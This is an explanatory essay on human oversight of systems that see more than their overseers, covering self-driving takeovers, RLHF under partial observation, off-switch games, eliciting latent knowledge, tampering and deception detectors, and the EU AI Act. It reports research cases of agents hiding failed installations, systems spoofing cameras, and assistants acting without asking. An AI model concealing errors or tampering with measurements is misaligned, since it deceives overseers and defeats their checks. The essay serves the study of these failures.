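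*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* tested 30 people in a simulator and found that how far they could see had no significant effect on their reaction time, which averaged 3.12 seconds. The sample was small, but if the result holds, poor visibility reduces the time drivers have to react without reducing the time they need. When a car hands over control because fog or low sun has blinded its cameras, the driver has to see through the same fog or sun, so the backup can fail for the same reason as the system.

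The table shows the highest speed from which a car could stop for a stationary obstacle at the edge of its view, assuming hard braking on a dry road. In one column the car brakes by itself half a second after the obstacle appears, and in the other a driver takes four seconds to take over and brake.

| Distance visible | Car brakes by itself | Driver takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 178 km/h | 115 km/h |
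| 100 m | 123 km/h | 67 km/h |
| 40 m | 73 km/h | 31 km/h |

For a driver who needs 16.3 seconds, the limit with 100 metres of visibility is about 22 km/h. The column for automatic braking is optimistic because it assumes that the software recognises every obstacle at once. On Li and colleagues' track, the cars drove at a cardboard box without recognising it. A car that slows as soon as visibility drops gives both its software and its driver more time, and it can slow down before anyone knows whether there is something in the fog.

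## What can people oversee when they too see only part of what happens?

A driver who takes over from a self-driving car in fog has to look through the same fog. Many overseers are in a worse position, because the system they supervise has information they can't see. For example, a manager reviewing an AI agent's day of work may see only a summary and a log, while the agent processed hundreds of files and web pages.

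The manager's approval is also a decision based on a belief. If she sees everything relevant, her approval is good evidence that the work is good. But if the agent sees more than she does, her approval shows only that the work looks good to her, and the agent may be able to make it look better without improving it. This matters most when engineers use people's approval to train the system.

### Rewarding what looks good

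Companies train chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of results and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the system towards results that this model scores highly. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when the system sees the full state but the people see only part of it. They model a rater who forms a belief about what happened from what she can observe, and who tends to prefer the result with the higher expected value. Because the training process treats her choices as if she had seen everything, even unlimited ratings would teach the system to maximise her estimate of the value, which may differ from the true value.

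She can make two kinds of error. Her *overestimation error* is how much better a result looks to her than it is, and her *underestimation error* is how much worse it looks. Lang and colleagues use these to define two effects, each relative to the behaviour that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the system's behaviour looks better to the rater, and she overestimates it by more on average.
- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the system's behaviour by less on average, but the true result is worse.

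The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it. This leaves the adviser better informed but is a worse use of the hour, because there is no time left to plan. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

Lang and colleagues assume that each state always produces the same observation. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, training produces at least one of the two effects. This is because how good a behaviour looks equals how good it is, plus the rater's average overestimation, minus the rater's average underestimation. So a worse behaviour can look better than another only if the rater overestimates it more or underestimates it less.

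In one example, an agent installs a driver for a graphics chip, which is worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that runs programs on the chip. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more point. The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, she can't tell whether the agent stopped after installing the driver or hid a failed CUDA installation.

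The table shows each behaviour's average score in two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure when the log is silent. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and she puts that chance at 90%.

| What the agent does after the driver | Case 1: true score | Case 1: score as it looks | Case 2: true score | Case 2: score as it looks |
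|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, an open failure scores −4 points and a hidden one scores −5. But a rater who sees a silent log thinks 1 and −5 are equally likely, which averages −2, so the rater scores a hidden failure above an open one. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Training would favour openness only if the rater were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

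In the second case she is that suspicious. The agent should stop, because CUDA will probably fail, but stopping leaves a silent log, which she reads as concealment. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation anyway, where she can see it, a problem called overjustification. If she were less suspicious, training would teach the agent to hide errors instead, so no level of suspicion produces the right behaviour here.

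Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew exactly how the system behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would judge it correctly on average, but they call this unrealistic. They also tried correcting for the rater's partial view during training. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of four test cases, though they credit one of those to luck. It failed in the first case above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so one can't infer from the ratings how the rater would value each outcome separately. The method also requires knowing what the rater believes after each observation, which is hard to find out about a real person.

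These examples are tiny and use simulated raters, but experiments with people point the same way. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people with limited time judge a model's answers from before and after ordinary RLHF. The judges accepted wrong answers more often after the training, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems, although the model had not improved at either task. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), participants with little knowledge of a subject also sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident.

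### When does a system wait for permission?

An overseer can also refuse permission or switch a system off, if the system lets her. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides. Suppose an action will either gain 4 points or lose 6, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. Acting at once averages −1 and switching off scores 0. Waiting averages 2, because the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. A robot that wants what the human wants, but is unsure what that is, should therefore wait.

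This relies on the human knowing everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their first example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files, written for one of two versions of an operating system. The human knows which version her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0:

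| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human refuses on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it averages 2. Over all four combinations, the average score is 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly, and works with a perfectly rational human, should sometimes act without asking her.

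Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait without losing anything, and if the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to. It seems to follow that telling her more should make the assistant wait more often, but their second example shows that it can do the opposite:

| | Code of type A | Code of type B |
|---|---|---|
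| Computer runs 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Computer runs 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human knows only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2. The best plan, in which the assistant always asks and she agrees only on version 2.0, averages 1 point. If she learns the exact version and the assistant still always asks, the average rises to 1.17. If the assistant instead runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, the average is 1.33. She then knows that every request concerns type B, so she can refuse on version 1.0, where type B would lose 5 points, and agree on the other two. The extra information therefore makes it worthwhile for the assistant to ask less often.

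More information never lowers the best achievable score in this model, so the reduced deference is a loss only if the scores are wrong. Suppose that, in the first example, running the older code on version 2.0 loses 10 points, but the assistant counts it as a loss of 1. The plan that the assistant scored at 1.75 then averages −0.5. An assistant that always asked would score 0, since a human with the right figures would refuse every time. Someone who doubts that a system's goals match her own therefore has a reason to require it to ask, even if that means a lower score when the goals do match.

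The results assume that the human and the assistant want exactly the same thing and play the best possible pair of strategies. They also assume that both know the rules of the game, that asking carries no penalty, and that there is only one decision. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice. One remedy is for the assistant to tell the human everything it has observed, after which it can always wait. But if it can send only a few possible messages, adding one more can make it wait less.

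### Asking the system what it knows

A full report from the system would help only if it were honest. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe why it may be hard to train a system to report honestly. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It uses a model to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people rate most highly. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some of these end with the camera showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. That video looks identical to one in which the diamond is safe, so people rate the two equally.

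Nevertheless, the model probably represents the difference internally, because it has to account for the tampering to predict what a compromised camera will show. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting at this information *eliciting latent knowledge*. One approach is to train an extra component, a *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Engineers can train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays accurate in harder ones.

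Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* puts into words what the model has worked out about the vault. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. They agree on every case that people understand, so training on those cases favours neither. They disagree only when the video fools people, which is when the answer matters. If the people labelling the training data make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

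More cameras would be harder to fool all at once, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on this, because it may fail against a system with sophisticated enough plans. They also think it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. Soon afterwards, their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, described the problem as unsolved in the worst case. For each training strategy it had thought of, it could describe a situation in which the model would give plainly wrong answers even though it had the information to answer correctly. It added that such situations might never arise in practice.

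*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how thorough each evaluation is, so that when people use the model, they can ask it to behave as though the evaluator were ideal.

### Experiments on tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests this problem with four sets of text examples, each with several measurements of whether something good happened. In one set, short programs add and remove objects from a simulated vault, and three checks measure whether a diamond is still inside. Sometimes all three are positive even though the diamond is gone. A detector has to separate these fake successes from real ones. It can learn from simple cases, where the measurements are always right, and from harder cases, with no labels showing which measurements are wrong.

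One of their methods uses disagreement between measurements, like the comparison of two vanes on the 737 MAX. The researchers trained a detector to recognise distinctive patterns inside the model when measurements disagree, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed.

The new methods beat simple ones on most of the sets but were less accurate than a model trained on the true answers. The most realistic set contains programs that pass their tests but are still wrong, and none of the new methods closed much of that gap there. The researchers also wrote the tampering into the examples themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how a model that had learned to tamper would behave.

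Later experiments used models deliberately trained to be unreliable. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that a model trained to give wrong answers in some contexts still represents the right ones internally. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in a question and to use a faulty shortcut when other names appeared. They trained detectors on normal internal activity to flag anything unusual.

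The same detector averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on one model, Mistral 7B, and 0.79 on the other, Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.79, the detector rates a randomly chosen faulty answer as less suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one about a fifth of the time. On Llama's questions outside arithmetic, many detectors performed close to chance, and none worked well across all models and tasks. Detection also became harder when the researchers used more names, which suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising the names in earlier tests. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful in low-stakes settings but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones.

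The newest results are just as uneven. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In one earlier study it cites, probes detected deceptive answers with an AUROC of at least 0.96. In another, after the models were trained further, the average on unfamiliar subjects fell to 0.376, which is worse than guessing. Nothing in that training targeted the probes. When the researchers fitted new probes to examples of both honest and deceptive behaviour, the probes scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely. The information was still in the model, but the earlier kind of probe had learned to misread it, which is another case of distribution shift, here affecting the overseer's instrument.

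A model may also fail to report something that affected its own processing. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tested 19 models by changing their answers as they wrote them. The change measurably affected every model's later predictions, but almost none of the models reported it. The few that mentioned something odd attributed it to an innocent cause, such as a typing error.

All these methods have limits that matter for oversight. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) claims that its test works only on models that nobody has trained to defeat it. Researchers also mostly test on artificial stand-ins for deceptive models because, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points out, natural ones aren't readily available. For now, readings of a model's internal state are best treated as data from one more noisy sensor.

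### Records, warnings and independent checks

Without waiting for better detectors, overseers can record what a system observed as well as what it did. Uber could test newer software on the Tempe crash only because the car had stored its sensor data. A log of actions alone would have shown that the car braked too late, but not why. For a language-model agent, the record would include the files and tool outputs it received and when it received them. A separate program should write the record so that the agent can't choose what to leave out.

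The system should also report to its overseer what it can't observe. A driver needs to know when glare is blinding the car's cameras, and a manager who reads "all tests passed" needs to know if the agent couldn't open a third of the files.

Finally, someone should measure outcomes in a way the system doesn't control. In the CUDA example, suppose the rater inspects the computer itself after a random sample of the silent logs. A hidden failure then looks like −5 if she inspects it and −2 if she doesn't, while an open failure always looks like −4. Hiding stops being worthwhile once she inspects more than two-thirds of the silent logs. If she scores any concealment she discovers at −100, she needs to inspect only about one in fifty. But harsh penalties do damage when an inspection is mistaken, and they could push the system towards overjustification.

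Independent measurement matters for companies too, since their own records may be incomplete, as Tesla's crash reports may have been. Outside auditors have a similar problem because they see only what a company lets them see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses four open models to examine how an auditor's level of access affects how well it can detect lies. Some levels include access to the model's internal activity.

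### What European law requires

The EU AI Act turns some of this into legal duties for *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, migration and essential services. Article 14 covers human oversight. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
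- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example through backups, and must resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate its data or inputs. Article 12 requires automatic logs of events, but it specifically lists input data among the things to record only for remote biometric identification. A provider could therefore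 comply and still be unable to reconstruct everything its system had observed.

These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

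The Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, although the European Commission must take the same requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. Article 14 also can't give overseers information that nobody has. It requires that they be able to notice abnormal behaviour, but the experiments on tampered measurements suggest that this can be very difficult when a system's results look normal.

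### The price of sensing everything

A system that perceives everything relevant to human affairs has to perceive people. In practice, then, anyone who argues for complete perception is arguing for collecting data on everyone, and should count that as a drawback.

The case for wider collection is serious. The fever model needed a record of outbreaks, and a hospital that doesn't record skin tone can't discover that its oximeters give misleading readings for darker-skinned patients. European lawmakers have accepted part of this case. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect some kinds of bias. Larry Ellison's plan to pool a country's health records might well reveal dangerous drug side effects that no single hospital could detect. People also can't always know in advance which facts will matter, and that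 is a reason to collect more than seems necessary.

One objection is that removing names does not make such data anonymous. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Pooled data also attracts thieves. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. The stolen data included fingerprints, which people can't change as they would a password.

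Surveillance also changes what people do. Ellison presented this as a benefit in September 2024, when he told financial analysts that constant recording would keep police and citizens on their best behaviour. But people who think they are being watched also avoid lawful activities. Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. This effect restricts people's freedom and makes the data a less accurate picture of how they would otherwise behave.

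It also matters who holds the data. An organisation that has data on everyone, but that few people can inspect, has the same advantage over courts, journalists and voters that a well-informed AI system has over its overseer, because it can choose which facts to show them. It can also use the data for purposes that the people who supplied it never agreed to. In 1942, for example, the US Census Bureau gave the army neighbourhood-level figures on Japanese Americans, which helped the army round them up for internment. Access controls and legal limits help, but a later government can remove them and keep the data.

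Watching everyone is also an inefficient way to find rare cases. Suppose 100 people in a city of 10 million are planning an attack. A system that detects 99% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Police would have to investigate about a hundred people for each attacker they found, and each investigation would intrude further on someone's privacy.

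Recording everything a robotaxi's sensors detect helps people oversee it, but also captures the people on the pavement. Police in California and Arizona have already served warrants on Waymo for its footage. Keeping detailed recordings only around crashes and near misses would preserve most of what investigators need. Deleting the rest quickly would protect most passers-by, but it would also destroy evidence of any failure nobody noticed at the time.

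One way to limit collection is to gather only data that could change a decision. European data protection law similarly limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Such limits are hard to apply to facts whose importance nobody has discovered yet, like the outbreak in the fever example. But finding out whether a fact matters usually requires data from only a sample of the population. The proposed US test for oximeters, for example, needs only a group of volunteers, and it can show that a device is biased without recording anyone else's skin tone.
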